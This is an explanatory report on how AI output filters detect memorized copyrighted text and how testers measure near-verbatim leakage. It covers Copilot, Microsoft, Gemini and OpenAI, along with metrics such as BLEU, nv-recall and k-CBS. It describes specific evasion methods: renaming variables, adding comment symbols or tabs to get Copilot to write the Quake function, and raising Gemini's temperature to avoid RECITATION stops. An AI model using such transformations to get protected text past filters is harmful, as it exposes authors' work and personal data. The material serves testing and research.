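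Ippolito and colleagues suggest that the filter leave out collections that a model may freely reproduce, such as Wikipedia and legal documents. The filter would then stop blocking the titles of laws, and n could stay the same for all other text. But someone has to decide which collections are safe, and a public legal archive may contain people's names and addresses.

### GitHub Copilot

GitHub introduced Copilot's filter in June 2022. According to GitHub's current documentation, the filter takes about 150 characters, made up of a suggestion and the code around it, and compares them with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. A short suggestion can therefore match when combined with code already in the file. The index doesn't cover private repositories or code published elsewhere. GitHub refreshes it every few months, so Copilot can miss recent code or report a match with a file that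 its owner has since deleted.

Users can choose to block matching suggestions or see them with a reference. GitHub's announcement of the second option describes a notification that shows the matching code, the file where it appears and any licence the software detected. A programmer can then comply with the licence instead of losing the suggestion. GitHub also promises to cover certain legal claims against its business customers if they use the filter or follow the cited licences, which gives them a reason to keep the check on.

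GitHub's *Preview*, an earlier post about this feature, explains why blocking every match is sometimes the wrong response. Its example is a line of JavaScript that starts a page built with React, a popular programming library. The line appears word for word in thousands of files under many different licences because it is the conventional way to do the job. It has only about 65 characters, but several conventional lines in their usual order could easily reach 150. GitHub says matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions, but it doesn't say how many of those matches are conventional code rather than a particular programmer's distinctive work.

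GitHub has published less about how the matching works. Its time limit of 10 to 20 milliseconds for searching billions of files suggests a fast lookup in a prepared index, not a detailed comparison of what programs do. Copilot can name the matching file, so the index can't be only a Bloom filter, which gives a yes or no and doesn't record where an entry came from. In its 2022 FAQ, GitHub promised to catch "near matches" as well as exact ones, ignoring differences in spacing. It didn't define a near match, but the French version of the *Quake* function got past the filter that year, which suggests that code with renamed variables didn't count as one.

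### Microsoft's protected-material detection

Microsoft sells its filter as a service, so that other businesses can check the output of whatever model they use. It has one check for text and another for code. Microsoft's guide to the service sets separate limits for different kinds of text. Austen's 117-character sentence would be long enough to exceed some of them but not others:

| Kind of text | Length that counts as a violation | Is a 23-word, 117-character sentence long enough? |
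|---|---|---|
| Song lyrics | More than 11 words | Yes |
| Stories, creative names and descriptions in recipes | 40 characters or more | Yes |
| News articles | More than 200 characters | No |
| Selected web content | More than 200 characters | No |
| For comparison: code in GitHub Copilot | About 150 characters | No |

The different limits reflect how much a short extract is worth. Twelve words may be the whole chorus of a song but only a small part of a news report. For recipes, the guide allows lists of ingredients and basic instructions, which have little or no copyright protection, and applies the 40-character limit to the personal stories and creative descriptions around them. The "selected web content" is a single website, the medical site WebMD. Books are not among the four categories, so a business can't assume that this service will stop its chatbot from reciting novels.

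Besides exact copying, Microsoft's rules for news cover more than 200 characters that are "substantially similar" to a block of text in an article, and they allow a summary only if it is brief, factual and clearly labelled as such. String matching alone could not apply these rules, since it can't tell whether a text is factual. Microsoft may use another kind of classifier for them, or the rules may describe the service's aims more than what it reliably detects. The guide doesn't explain how the service measures similarity or list the languages it covers. A buyer should test the service with known lyrics and articles in each language that the buyer's customers use.

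The code check's index stops at April 6, 2023, and Microsoft warns customers that the service won't detect code added to GitHub after that date. GitHub says the service draws on the same code-referencing system as Copilot. If so, the two products can still give different results for the same function because Copilot's index is newer. A test that uses only famous old code would not reveal this difference.

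### Gemini's RECITATION stop

When Google's Gemini stops in the middle of an answer, its API returns a code for the reason. The code RECITATION means the response was "flagged for unauthorized citations", according to Google Cloud's reference pages. It sometimes comes with a web address and the start and end positions of the matching text, so a developer can see which passage the filter flagged and the source it matched.

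Older versions of Google's software libraries give more detail by listing the data fields that a recitation check could return. One list shows that the check could run on a stream of text and track its progress. It compared the text with the model's training data and with a "dynamic" data source, which the list doesn't define. Each matching segment led to one of three actions: block it, cite its source or do nothing. If the actions differed between segments, the strictest one applied to the whole input. According to another list, text that the check didn't find in any source led to no action.

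Google's reference page *Class* adds that the result for each segment could include the dataset it came from and the number of documents that contained it. Google could use that number to allow stock phrases, which appear in thousands of documents, while still blocking a passage that appears in only one novel. The field lists don't show whether it does. They describe the format of a result but not the rule that produces it, and they give no minimum length for a match. Anyone who wants to know Gemini's threshold has to estimate it by experiment, and the current system may no longer work as these older lists suggest.

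### OpenAI's filter

OpenAI has a filter too, though it is harder to find out how it works. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that a judge ordered the company to hand over 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter to block regurgitation of protected books and news articles. These logs could serve as a baseline for judging how much difference the filter made.

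In their request for sanctions over ChatGPT's logs, News Plaintiffs (2026) quote a May 2025 declaration in which an OpenAI witness said that searching a large set of logs for particular content would require a custom system for finding n-grams or similar strings. The publishers allege that OpenAI already had search tools, which they trace to an effort called Project Giraffe, but most of the details are redacted. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* that an OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false".

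Whoever is right, the dispute gives little indication of how OpenAI's filter matches text, because searching old logs is different from filtering new answers. A filter looks up one answer at a time in an index the company has already built, while a log search has to retrieve and decompress billions of old conversations before it can compare them. A company could therefore have a fast filter and still find it expensive to search its logs.

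### What Gemini users say it blocks by mistake

Developers have complained about RECITATION on Google's forums since at least the Gemini 1.5 models. Their posts show the kinds of ordinary work that the filter can interrupt, but not how often it makes mistakes, because people who had no trouble had little reason to write.

Several users were working with their own documents. Daniel, in *finishReason*, describes a legal assistant that runs on a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash and summarizes contracts, leases and police or court reports that its users upload. The stops kept recurring and were becoming more frequent. In one case, the user had supplied about 255,000 tokens and the answer ended after 347. The post doesn't identify the text that matched, but leases and contracts contain many standard clauses that also appear in public documents. A filter that finds such a clause online can't detect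 that the lease belongs to the user.

Filters can also block people who own a text or have permission to copy it. In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, Halas describes trying to translate or modify material from a personal website, which was the only source Gemini cited. Someone replied that the check could not be bypassed. In *Encountering the finishReason*, another user reports that the filter kept stopping a program that extracts text from documents, although the user had permission to copy them and said so in the prompt. That user asked Google for a list of approved sources. This would help, but Google would need some way to verify ownership, since anyone can claim permission in a prompt.

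These users supplied the text themselves, but a filter that compares only the output with its index treats text copied from the prompt the same as text recalled from training. A company could exempt any run of words that also appears in the user's prompt. This would reveal nothing the user didn't already have, though the company might still worry about helping people reproduce other authors' work.

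The translation complaints are harder to judge. In *Is there a workaround for the 'Recitation' response?*, a user asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to translate what the user described as a 2,000-year-old religious text in Hebrew. The filter stopped the answer and cited a page on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, as the source of more than 1,800 characters. The user thought this absurd because the original is so old, but the page also contained a translation of part of the text, which Gemini's answer may have resembled. Sefaria's texts have various licences, and if that translation was in copyright, the block may have been what Google intended. Another person in the discussion got 3,000 tokens of the translation from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which suggests that the result depends on each model's wording.

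The clearest mistakes involve text with hardly any content to protect. A user in *No response due to RECITATION finishReason* found that transcribing noisy audio often triggered the filter when the transcript contained long repetitions such as "na na na". String matching would explain this, because every run of ten "na"s is identical, so one song in the index is enough to block them all. In the same discussion, the filter also blocked a developer who was asking Gemini to tidy up user-supplied code and another who was processing public documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION* describes the filter stopping a response to an ordinary request for a function that connects to a database, probably because there are only a few sensible ways to write one.

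Users disagree about whether retrying helps. One developer in the discussion about audio recommends it, since the same prompt may produce different wording the next time. But a user in *Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search* reports that the same question about their own files failed every time. Both could be right, because retrying helps only if the model has a reasonable chance of writing something else.

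One user quotes advice from Google to make the prompt as unusual as possible and to raise the temperature, a setting that makes the model choose less probable words more often. The user with the audio recordings raised it to 1 and found that this solved the problem. This works by making the output less similar to the text in the index, which is also how someone would evade the filter on purpose. For a person who needs the exact wording of a lease, an answer with less probable words may be worse than no answer.

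## Measuring leakage when the wording has changed

When a developer raises Gemini's temperature and the filter stops blocking the output, the new answer may be original, or it may be the same passage with a few words changed. To find out, a tester has to compare the answer with the reference text, using a score that can detect a copy even when some words differ.

### The steps of a test

1. Choose the reference texts. They should include passages the model has probably memorized, such as the openings of famous books, because almost any filter looks good on text the model never learned. Record the edition, since two editions of a novel can differ in spelling and punctuation. Also choose similar texts that the model can't have memorized, to serve as controls.
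2. Choose the transformations, such as new names, a translation, an encoding and a redaction. Keep one request with no transformation, which shows whether the safeguard works at all.
3. Generate several answers to each request with the same settings. Record the model version, the date, the number of attempts, and every refusal or blocked answer. Commercial systems change, and Ahmed and colleagues confined their experiments to about a month for that reason.
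4. Undo the transformation where possible, by converting the answer to lower case, decoding it or translating it back.
5. Compare the answer with the reference text both before and after step 4. The first score shows how much a string-matching filter had to work with, and the second shows how much of the text a reader can recover.
6. Score the controls in the same way, and count as leakage only what clearly exceeds them.

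The fourth step can make a test show leaks that never happened. A translation program that has memorized *Pride and Prejudice* might turn even a loose French paraphrase into Austen's exact words. Similarly, if a tester asks a second language model to fill the gaps in a redacted answer, the missing words may come from the second model's memory. The tester can check for this by giving the tool a loose paraphrase and seeing whether it returns the original wording.

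### Scores for a single passage

The simplest score is the longest common run, the longest series of consecutive words that appears in both texts:

longest-run share = words in the longest common run ÷ words in the reference text

Ahmed and colleagues used this score, with a cut-off of 60%, to decide whether a model had continued a book's opening well enough to justify more prompts. They did not treat a passing score as proof of extraction.

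Edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Dividing by length makes it comparable between passages:

edit similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

A tester can count the edits in words, tokens or characters.

Researchers designed BLEU, the third score, to compare machine translations with human ones. It combines the matches for n-grams of one to four words:

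BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here pₙ is the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference text, counting each at most as often as it occurs there. If the answer is shorter than the reference text, the factor b is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the reference text and c the number in the answer. Otherwise b is 1.

The previous section changed "man" to "gentleman" and "want" to "need" in Austen's 23-word sentence. The longest unchanged run is nine words, or 39% of the sentence. Two substitutions give a word-level edit similarity of 1 − 2/23, or 91%. For BLEU, 21 of 23 words, 18 of 22 pairs, 15 of 21 triples and 12 of 20 runs of four match, which gives a score of 0.752. Ippolito and colleagues counted an answer as memorized if its BLEU score was above 0.75, so this sentence would just barely count as memorized.

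The table applies the same scores to other versions. The scores ignore capitals and punctuation and count each blank as a word. The literal translation back from French is "It is a universally recognized truth that an unmarried man in possession of a fine fortune must need a wife."

| Version of the sentence | Longest common run | Word-level edit similarity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two words changed | 9 words (39%) | 91% | 0.75 |
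| Also "universally" changed to "widely" | 9 words (39%) | 87% | 0.62 |
| Six words blanked out | 5 words (22%) | 74% | 0.32 |
| French | 1 word (4%) | 9% | 0 |
| French, translated literally back | 5 words (22%) | 57% | 0.26 |
| Each letter moved one place | 0 words (0%) | 0% | 0 |
| The same, after decoding | 23 words (100%) | 100% | 1 |

The longest common run ignores everything outside that run, so the third changed word doesn't affect it. Edit similarity handles scattered changes well but reordering poorly. If a chatbot swapped the two halves of a page, edit similarity would fall sharply although every word was copied, while BLEU would hardly change. But BLEU is sensitive to scattered changes. A third changed word takes the Austen sentence from just above the cut-off to far below it, because that word breaks up to four n-grams of each length.

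Ippolito and colleagues chose the 0.75 cut-off by looking at examples, not from theory, and doubted that a human judge would call every answer above it a copy. Small scoring choices also matter near the cut-off. If commas and full stops count as words, the score for the sentence with two changes rises from 0.75 to 0.78. A tester should therefore publish the exact settings and preferably the distribution of scores, not only the number of answers above a cut-off.

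None of the three scores detects the French version unless it is first translated back into English. Detecting it without translation requires comparing meanings, for example with an AI judge. The scores also give every word equal weight. If a model recites "John Smith's phone number is 555-0142" with one wrong digit, five of the six words match, even though the answer doesn't reveal his real number. For personal data, a tester should check whether the answer contains the correct fact.

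### Scores for a whole book

Over a whole book, a model may copy long passages, skip some and add text of its own. Ahmed and colleagues designed near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall, for this situation. After light normalization, the calculation works as follows:

1. Find the runs of words that appear in both texts in the same order.
2. Join neighbouring runs if no more than two unmatched words separate them in either text and the two gaps differ by at most one word. Then discard any passage with fewer than 20 matching words.
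3. Join the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words, if the gaps differ by at most three. Discard any passage with fewer than 100 matching words.
4. Add up the matching words that are left, called m, and divide by the number of words in the book:

nv-recall = m ÷ words in the book

The words in the gaps never count toward m. Suppose a chatbot recites a 300-word page with every tenth word changed. The longest common run is nine words, or 3% of the page, but the joining steps connect all the runs, so nv-recall for the page is 90%.

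Even with joining, nv-recall can miss copying. If the chatbot copies 15 words, changes three, copies another 15 and so on, about 83% of the words are still the author's, but nv-recall is zero. The gaps are too wide for the first round of joining, and each run is too short to be kept on its own. The score also misses passages that come out in a different order. Ahmed and colleagues accepted such losses to avoid counting coincidences. GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* scored exactly zero even though it kept the novel's characters and parts of its plot.

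Book coverage, written bmc@k, pools the answers to many prompts:

bmc@k = words of the book inside at least one matching run of k or more words, in any answer ÷ words in the book

Each word of the book counts once, however many answers contain it, and the order of the answers doesn't matter, so the measure suits a test that asks for a book scene by scene. The score depends heavily on k. For the Austen sentence with two changed words, bmc@5 is 18 of 23 words, or 78%, while bmc@10 is zero. A small k tolerates more changes but also counts stock phrases, so a bmc@5 of 20% could come from a few long copied passages or from many short coincidental matches. Reporting the longest run as well helps to distinguish the two.

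### The probability of a near copy

The scores so far describe an answer the model has already written. They don't show how often the model would write such an answer. For an exact copy, a tester can multiply the probabilities of the 50 target tokens. For near copies, the tester has to add up the probabilities of every acceptable variant:

P(near copy) = Σ P(v | opening), over every 50-token text v within ε edits of the original

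The sum has too many terms to compute directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a 50-token passage in at most two tokens. Repeated sampling is also slow. If near copies have a combined probability of 1%, a tester needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Reliably measuring a probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000 attempts.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, introduced a shortcut called k-CBS. In their main experiments it worked like this:

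1. Give the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and take its 40 most probable next tokens.
2. Keep the 20 most probable continuations so far, and extend each with its own 40 most probable next tokens.
3. Repeat until the continuations are 50 tokens long. Keep all the results of the last step, up to 800.
4. Discard those more than five token edits from the original, and add up the probabilities of the rest.

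The total is a lower bound because the search may drop some near copies. The search takes about as much computation as 20 ordinary attempts. It works because memorized text stays close to the model's first choices. A 50-token continuation with a total probability of at least 0.1% can depart from the model's first choice at most nine times.

*How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the passage about "careless people" in *The Great Gatsby*. Given its opening, Meta's Llama 1 13B was slightly more likely to end the passage with an ellipsis (14.8%) than with Fitzgerald's full stop (14.3%). A test that looks only at the most probable continuation and requires an exact match would therefore detect no memorization. The probability of an exact or near copy was at least 71.6%, based on the copies that k-CBS found. In seven attempts,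 a user could expect the exact text about once and an exact or near copy about five times.

An outsider can't run k-CBS on a chatbot that doesn't reveal its token probabilities. The method also covers only the small changes a model makes when it continues an ordinary opening, so it would miss a French translation, which is far more than five edits from the English. A tester could use a published French translation as the target instead, but that would measure whether the model had memorized the translation.

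### How much exact matching misses

In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as much memorization with the BLEU cut-off as with exact matching. The k-CBS experiments allow a more careful comparison, because they vary two things separately: whether a match must be exact, and whether the tester looks at one continuation or many. The table gives the share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages extracted from OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data:

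| | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable continuation only | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Total probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Allowing small edits multiplied the count by 2.7 in the first row and 1.8 in the second. The lower-right figure is about four times the upper-left one, partly because it also considers more continuations. The rates stayed close to zero on 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the model's training, so the looser criterion was not just picking up predictable prose.

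The effect grew with model size in tests on *The Great Gatsby*. For Llama 2 70B, Cooper and colleagues found 4,324 extractable passages, and 1,606 of them passed the 0.1% threshold only when near copies were counted. Of those, 1,289 could not be generated verbatim under the sampling rule, because at least one correct token was not among the model's 40 most probable choices. Across the 1,606 passages, the total probability of generating a near copy averaged 8.6%, with a maximum of 86%.

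Many of the edits were trivial, such as a space after a dash, a different spelling or a changed comma. The researchers suggest that the models may have seen several editions of the novel. A filter that normalizes spacing and punctuation would recognize some of these copies. Exact matching therefore undercounts memorization even when nobody is trying to disguise the text, but the results don't show how much more text would get past a filter if someone deliberately transformed it.

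### Controls for chance and for the prompt

A model can score high without having memorized the reference text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. The researchers asked a chatbot version of OLMo 2 to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were not in it. The model repeated both sets equally often, because all the text was in the prompt.

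The same problem can be harder to spot. One published method searches for a short, strange-looking prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. It worked on Llama 2 13B for a famous saying by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues then got it to work for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The method's success is therefore not evidence that Llama memorized Gretzky's saying, though it may well have.

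They recommend scoring a set of controls that match the tested passages in source, format and length, and then calculating:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) ÷ (1 + number of controls)

If four of 999 controls score as high as the passage, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A tester who has decided in advance to accept a 1% risk of a false alarm can then report the passage as memorized. The risk applies to each passage separately, so testing 10,000 passages that the model never memorized would produce about 100 false alarms.

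Text published after a model's training ended makes a good control because the model can't have seen it. Ahmed and colleagues used a novel published on 31 July 2025, and none of the four commercial systems continued its opening successfully. The tester still has to check that the new text doesn't quote older material, as news reports and encyclopedia entries may.

Comparing the same answers with an unrelated book shows how much of the score could come from chance matches. If answers to prompts about *Pride and Prejudice* have a bmc@5 of 3% against an unrelated novel, roughly 3 percentage points of the score for Austen's novel could come from common phrases. The second book should be similar in length and style, since a long Victorian novel offers more chances for accidental matches than a short technical manual.

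A tester should also not count words that the prompt supplied. This matters most when the user asks the model to fill gaps. In the redacted Austen sentence, 17 of the 23 words are already in the prompt, so a model that simply repeated it would get an edit similarity of 74% without recalling anything. The tester should instead count how many of the six missing words the model restores. Some of those are easy to guess, so the tester should also give the model similar gaps in new text and see how many it fills correctly.

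Minimum lengths reduce coincidental matches but don't always eliminate them. When Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B to complete Wikipedia passages, it produced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages from its training data and 1.84% of the new ones. About 24% of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives. Ahmed and colleagues require passages of at least 100 words, which makes coincidence very unlikely but excludes poems, short code functions and personal data. For a phone number, a better control is a set of invented numbers in the same format. If the model gives the real number a much higher probability than the invented ones, that is evidence of memorization even though the number is short.

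Someone testing a filter rather than the model behind it may not need to prove memorization. If a chatbot looks up a news article and prints it in full, the filter has failed even though the text never came from the weights. The tester should still exclude text that the user supplied.

### Text that models completed after its removal

Language models can complete some passages word for word even when those passages have been removed from their training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained language models and collected the passages the models could complete exactly. They then deleted those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages.

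Near-duplicates of the deleted passages, with a few different words or characters, often remained in the data, and so did shorter overlapping pieces. A model can learn the complete passage from these even if a search for long exact copies finds nothing. Deleting exact copies from training data is therefore not enough to stop a model from reciting a text, for much the same reason that an exact-match filter isn't.

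The experiment especially weakens claims about which document was in the training data. If a model completes a paragraph from a newspaper's website, it may have learned the paragraph from that page, a syndicated copy or several long quotations, and the completion alone can't show which. The source matters in a lawsuit over how a company acquired its copies, but much less to a tester who wants to know whether users can get the paragraph.

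Cooper and colleagues reject the further conclusion that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization. Under their definition, a model that trained on a near-duplicate has effectively seen the passage, so completing it can still count as memorization. They require only that the model give the passage a higher probability than comparable text it has never seen, even as a near-duplicate. This answers the objection about near-duplicates but makes control texts harder to choose, because a search for exact matches can't establish that a text is new to the model.

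A passage can also pass their test without posing a practical risk. For Llama 3.1 70B and several books, a probability of 10⁻²¹ or less for a 50-token continuation was enough to indicate memorization, because comparable new text was even less likely. No user could make enough attempts to obtain such a passage. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage extractable only if the model has memorized it and would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts. That number is much smaller for a person typing into a chatbot than for a program sending a million requests.

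### Leaks in ordinary use and under deliberate testing

According to PayAuthors, OpenAI's brief of 23 October 2026 repeated its count of 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had explained the count in September in its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), which also covers several deliberate tests. A companion OpenAI brief (2026) gives figures for 212 books.

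| Test | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| News articles in 20 million ChatGPT conversations | "Verbatim" instances | 24 |
| Books in the same conversations | "Verbatim or near-verbatim" instances | 14 |
| OpenAI's prompts about 710 news works | Outputs with regurgitation | 0 of more than 68,000 |
| OpenAI's 9,400 adversarial prompts for 19 news works | Average share of the text recovered | 2.3% |
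| News publishers' 250 million prompts | Works partly recovered, and average share of each | Under 2.6% of works; under 4.4% of each |
| Authors' 5.3 million prompts for books | Longest copied run | 1,899 words |

Readers can't rank these results because their units differ. The first is one instance in about 830,000 conversations, while the publishers' 2.6% is a share of articles. The zero in the third row is weak evidence that those prompts were safer, because at the rate found in ordinary conversations, 68,000 outputs would contain fewer than 0.1 instances on average.

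In its September account of the 24 instances, OpenAI gives no minimum length and no rule for small differences. The longest verbatim passages the experts identified were 29 and 43 words. OpenAI calls the news count "verbatim" and the book count "verbatim or near-verbatim", which suggests the news search looked only for exact copies. If so, an article with its names changed would have counted only if a long enough stretch stayed intact, and a translated article would not have counted. The near-verbatim search for books may have caught a changed word or comma, but OpenAI doesn't say in the brief how many changes it allowed.

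The *New York Times* and the Daily News publishers use a more explicit rule, according to PPC Land. They seek judgment without a trial only where 80% of three-word sequences match and the texts share a run of 16 words. Their motion concerns training, so they did not design the rule to measure ChatGPT's answers. The Austen sentence with two changed words would fail both parts, because only 71% of its three-word sequences are intact and its longest matching run is nine words.

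The missing definition matters more because of how OpenAI filters its outputs. In the brief on books, the company describes a Bloom filter that checks answers, as the model generates them, against training sequences that internal tests found the model was especially likely to reproduce. Altered copies are more likely than exact ones to get through such a filter, so a search of the conversations for exact copies would miss the outputs the filter is worst at stopping.

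The publishers' own experts found similarly low rates, from 0.000002% to 0.00011%. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) cites the publishers' earlier estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million, contained relevant outputs. This estimate is higher because "relevant" covers more than copied text.

News Plaintiffs also dispute the sample. They allege that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 after a processing error. They say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had retrieved web pages. They also complain that OpenAI hampered their searches by blanking out publishers' names and web domains in the logs. OpenAI has rejected the allegations of misconduct. If the blanks fell inside copied passages, they would have interrupted matching runs,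 as redaction does in a chatbot's answer, and an exact search would have missed those passages too.

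## Testing changes of names, spelling and layout

A search for exact copies misses altered ones, whether it runs on old conversations or new answers. Ippolito and colleagues showed this in 2022 by getting well-known code past the filter in GitHub Copilot, a commercial product. They also tested whether other language models could reproduce memorized text in an altered style, and whether their own filter, MemFree, stopped near copies as well as exact ones.

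### The Copilot experiment

The researchers switched on Copilot's option to block suggestions that match public code. Their main example was the *Quake* function that approximates an inverse square root. It suits a memorization test because it contains the constant 0x5f3759df, which a programmer would be very unlikely to choose by chance. When they gave Copilot the function's original definition, the suggestions stopped just before the line with that constant.

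Small changes to the opening were enough to get the rest:

| Change to the opening | What Copilot then wrote |
|---|---|
| The symbol # before each line | The whole function word for word, with # before each line |
| French variable names | The rest of the function with French names |
| Spanish variable names | The rest with Spanish names |
| An underscore before each variable name | The rest with underscores |
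| A tab at the start of each line | The rest with tabs |

In Python, # marks a comment, which the computer ignores. The *Quake* function is in C, where # has a different use, so the first version wouldn't run as it stands. Anyone can delete the symbols with a text editor in a few seconds.

The French version changed only two variable names, "number" and "threehalfs", but they recur throughout the function and so break up the matching text. Leaving out spaces and comments, the longest run it shares with the original is about 53 characters, about a third of the length the filter needs for a match. The last line also differs. It multiplies the result by the input, which turns the inverse square root into an ordinary square root. The function's name had changed from Q_rsqrt to Q_sqrt, so the model may have adapted the code to fit the new name.

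The same kinds of changes also got a standard list-sorting routine past the filter. The French version had translated comments as well as new names, so a filter that checked only the comments would have missed it too.

Both functions are very widely copied, and Ippolito and colleagues don't report how many others they tried or how often each change worked. Their examples show that trivial changes could defeat the filter in 2022, but not how often such changes would work on ordinary code.

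### How a model can rename and recite at once

Copilot can change variable names as it writes a memorized function, without first writing the original and then editing it. A language model chooses each token based on all the text before it, so the opening can influence the variable names while training makes a particular sequence of operations very likely. Where the original multiplies "number" by 0.5, "nombre" becomes the most likely word because the model has just processed a function whose input is "nombre". The brackets, operators and constants stay the same.

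This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not examine the model's internals. Their own explanation is that the model was powerful enough to follow a style and recite memorized text at the same time. If so, changing the style should reduce recitation less in stronger models.

### Doubled spaces, lower case and capitals

The researchers tested this on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 Davinci and two sizes of Google's PaLM, with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. They chose documents that the models had probably memorized: 42 open-source licences, 100 famous speeches, 60 monologues, the openings of 77 novels, and hit songs. Each prompt was the first 100 words of a document, given unchanged, with every space doubled, in lower case or in capitals. The researchers compared the model's next 50 words with the real ones and counted the output as memorized if its BLEU score was above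 0.75.

The table adds up the results for the 279 documents other than songs. Two versions of the paper give different counts for the original GPT-3, and the table uses those from the later version.

| Model | Unchanged | Doubled spaces | Lower case | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci, original version | 55 | 9 | 32 | 1 |
| GPT-3 Davinci, later version | 53 | 38 | 45 | 16 |
| PaLM 62B | 77 | 38 | 52 | 11 |
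| PaLM 540B | 113 | 88 | 96 | 36 |

Ippolito and colleagues conclude that changing the style does not significantly reduce memorization. That is roughly right for lower case in the stronger models, but capitals reduce even PaLM 540B's recitations by about two thirds. Capitals split words into more tokens, and most passages probably appear in capitals rarely or never in a model's training data.

The results support the prediction about stronger models. With doubled spaces in the prompt, PaLM 540B kept 78% of its recitations and PaLM 62B kept 49%. With capitals, the shares were 32% and 14%. The two GPT-3 versions recited about equally many documents from unchanged prompts, but the later version kept many more of them after every change.

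The type of document mattered too. The later GPT-3 completed 30 of the 42 licences but only seven of the 77 novel openings, while PaLM 540B completed 28 licences and 30 novel openings. The researchers attribute such differences to the models' training data. Capitals reduced PaLM 540B's completions from 30 to two for novels, but only from 28 to 11 for licences. Licences may have been less affected because many already contain paragraphs in capitals.

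The 2021 list of hit songs served as a control because it was probably too recent to be in PaLM 540B's training data. The model completed six songs from that list and 23 from the 2011 list. The researchers did not expect zero completions for 2021, because several of that year's hits were new recordings of older songs, such as Christmas carols.

This experiment measured what the models could recall, not what a filter would let through. A filter that converts text to lower case and removes extra spaces would undo all three changes.

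### Near copies that nobody asked for

Copilot also produced near copies when the researchers gave it unaltered openings of texts that occur many times in the Pile. In the standard notice of a common software licence, it wrote "AS" for "as" and "OR" for "or", and left the last letter off "redistribute". In a block of code, it got parts of some names wrong. The rest of both texts matched the originals, and the filter let them through.

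Some outputs differed mainly in their spacing. This was surprising because GitHub says the filter ignores whitespace. The researchers suspected that it handled spaces but not tabs. The version of the *Quake* function with tabs supports this, although they say there could be other explanations.

Models make occasional mistakes when they recite memorized text. A filter that removes only exact copies still lets users see the copies with mistakes, so the model could get past the filter without detecting it.

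MemFree instead intervenes while the model is reciting and forces it to choose another token. The researchers tested it on GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters, chosen because their training data is public. Each model continued 30,000 passages from the Pile in the format of the 50-token test, always taking the most probable token that the filter allowed.

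MemFree removed almost all exact copies from the largest model's output, but the output still resembled the originals. Without the filter, the average character-level edit similarity rose with model size, reaching 0.89 for the largest model. With the filter, it stayed near 0.6 at every size, so the filter cancelled the extra copying by larger models. The 0.6 is hard to interpret, though, because two unrelated English passages also have some similarity by this measure, and the researchers don't report how much. The average could also come from a mixture of new text and close copies.

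The individual answers contained both. Sometimes one blocked token led the model to a completely different continuation. In other cases the model made a small change and resumed the original text:

- "Wildife" for "Wildlife"
- "quarter" for "Quarter"
- "claims" for "claim"
- "categories" for "sections"

The filter intervened most often at the first token after the prompt and about ten tokens later, when the next forbidden 10-gram could end.

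Many of the closest remaining copies were lists of numbers. In one list that counted up from 293, the model put a few numbers in the wrong order, and its output still scored 0.95 on BLEU. In another case, the model changed the web code in front of an email address but reproduced the address itself. That output passes a test for exact 10-grams, though it would fail any reasonable test for personal data. The filter also made 0.16% of the answers more similar to the original by more than 0.1, because blocking a token happened to steer the model back toward the original text.

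A later version of the paper repeats the test on Pythia 6.9B, another model trained on the Pile. Pythia produced more near copies than GPT-Neo, and MemFree was slightly less effective at reducing them.

### Which changes normalization can undo

A filter can handle many of these outputs by normalizing both the answer and the reference text before it compares them. It can't handle all of them, and some kinds of normalization destroy evidence:

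| Change | Can normalization undo it? |
|---|---|
| Extra spaces, tabs or line breaks | Yes, if it removes every kind of whitespace |
| Capitals or lower case | Yes |
| A comment symbol before each line | Yes, if it removes the symbol but keeps the text after it |
| Different punctuation | Yes in prose, but punctuation affects what code does |
| Singular changed to plural | Only if it reduces words to their stems |
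| A misspelling | Only if it also corrects spelling |
| A synonym | No |
| Numbers in a different order | No |
| New variable names | Only if it replaces every name with a placeholder |

Tools that compare code often delete comments first, because programmers can change them without affecting the program. If such a tool treated the # before each line of the *Quake* function as the start of a comment, it would delete the whole function and have nothing left to compare.

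For new names, the filter can number the variables in order of appearance. The following two lines of C, which add up a list of prices, then become identical:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| `for (i = 0; i < n; i++) total += price[i];` | `for (v1 = 0; v1 < v2; v1++) v3 += v4[v1];` |
| `for (j = 0; j < nombre; j++) somme += prix[j];` | `for (v1 = 0; v1 < v2; v1++) v3 += v4[v1];` |

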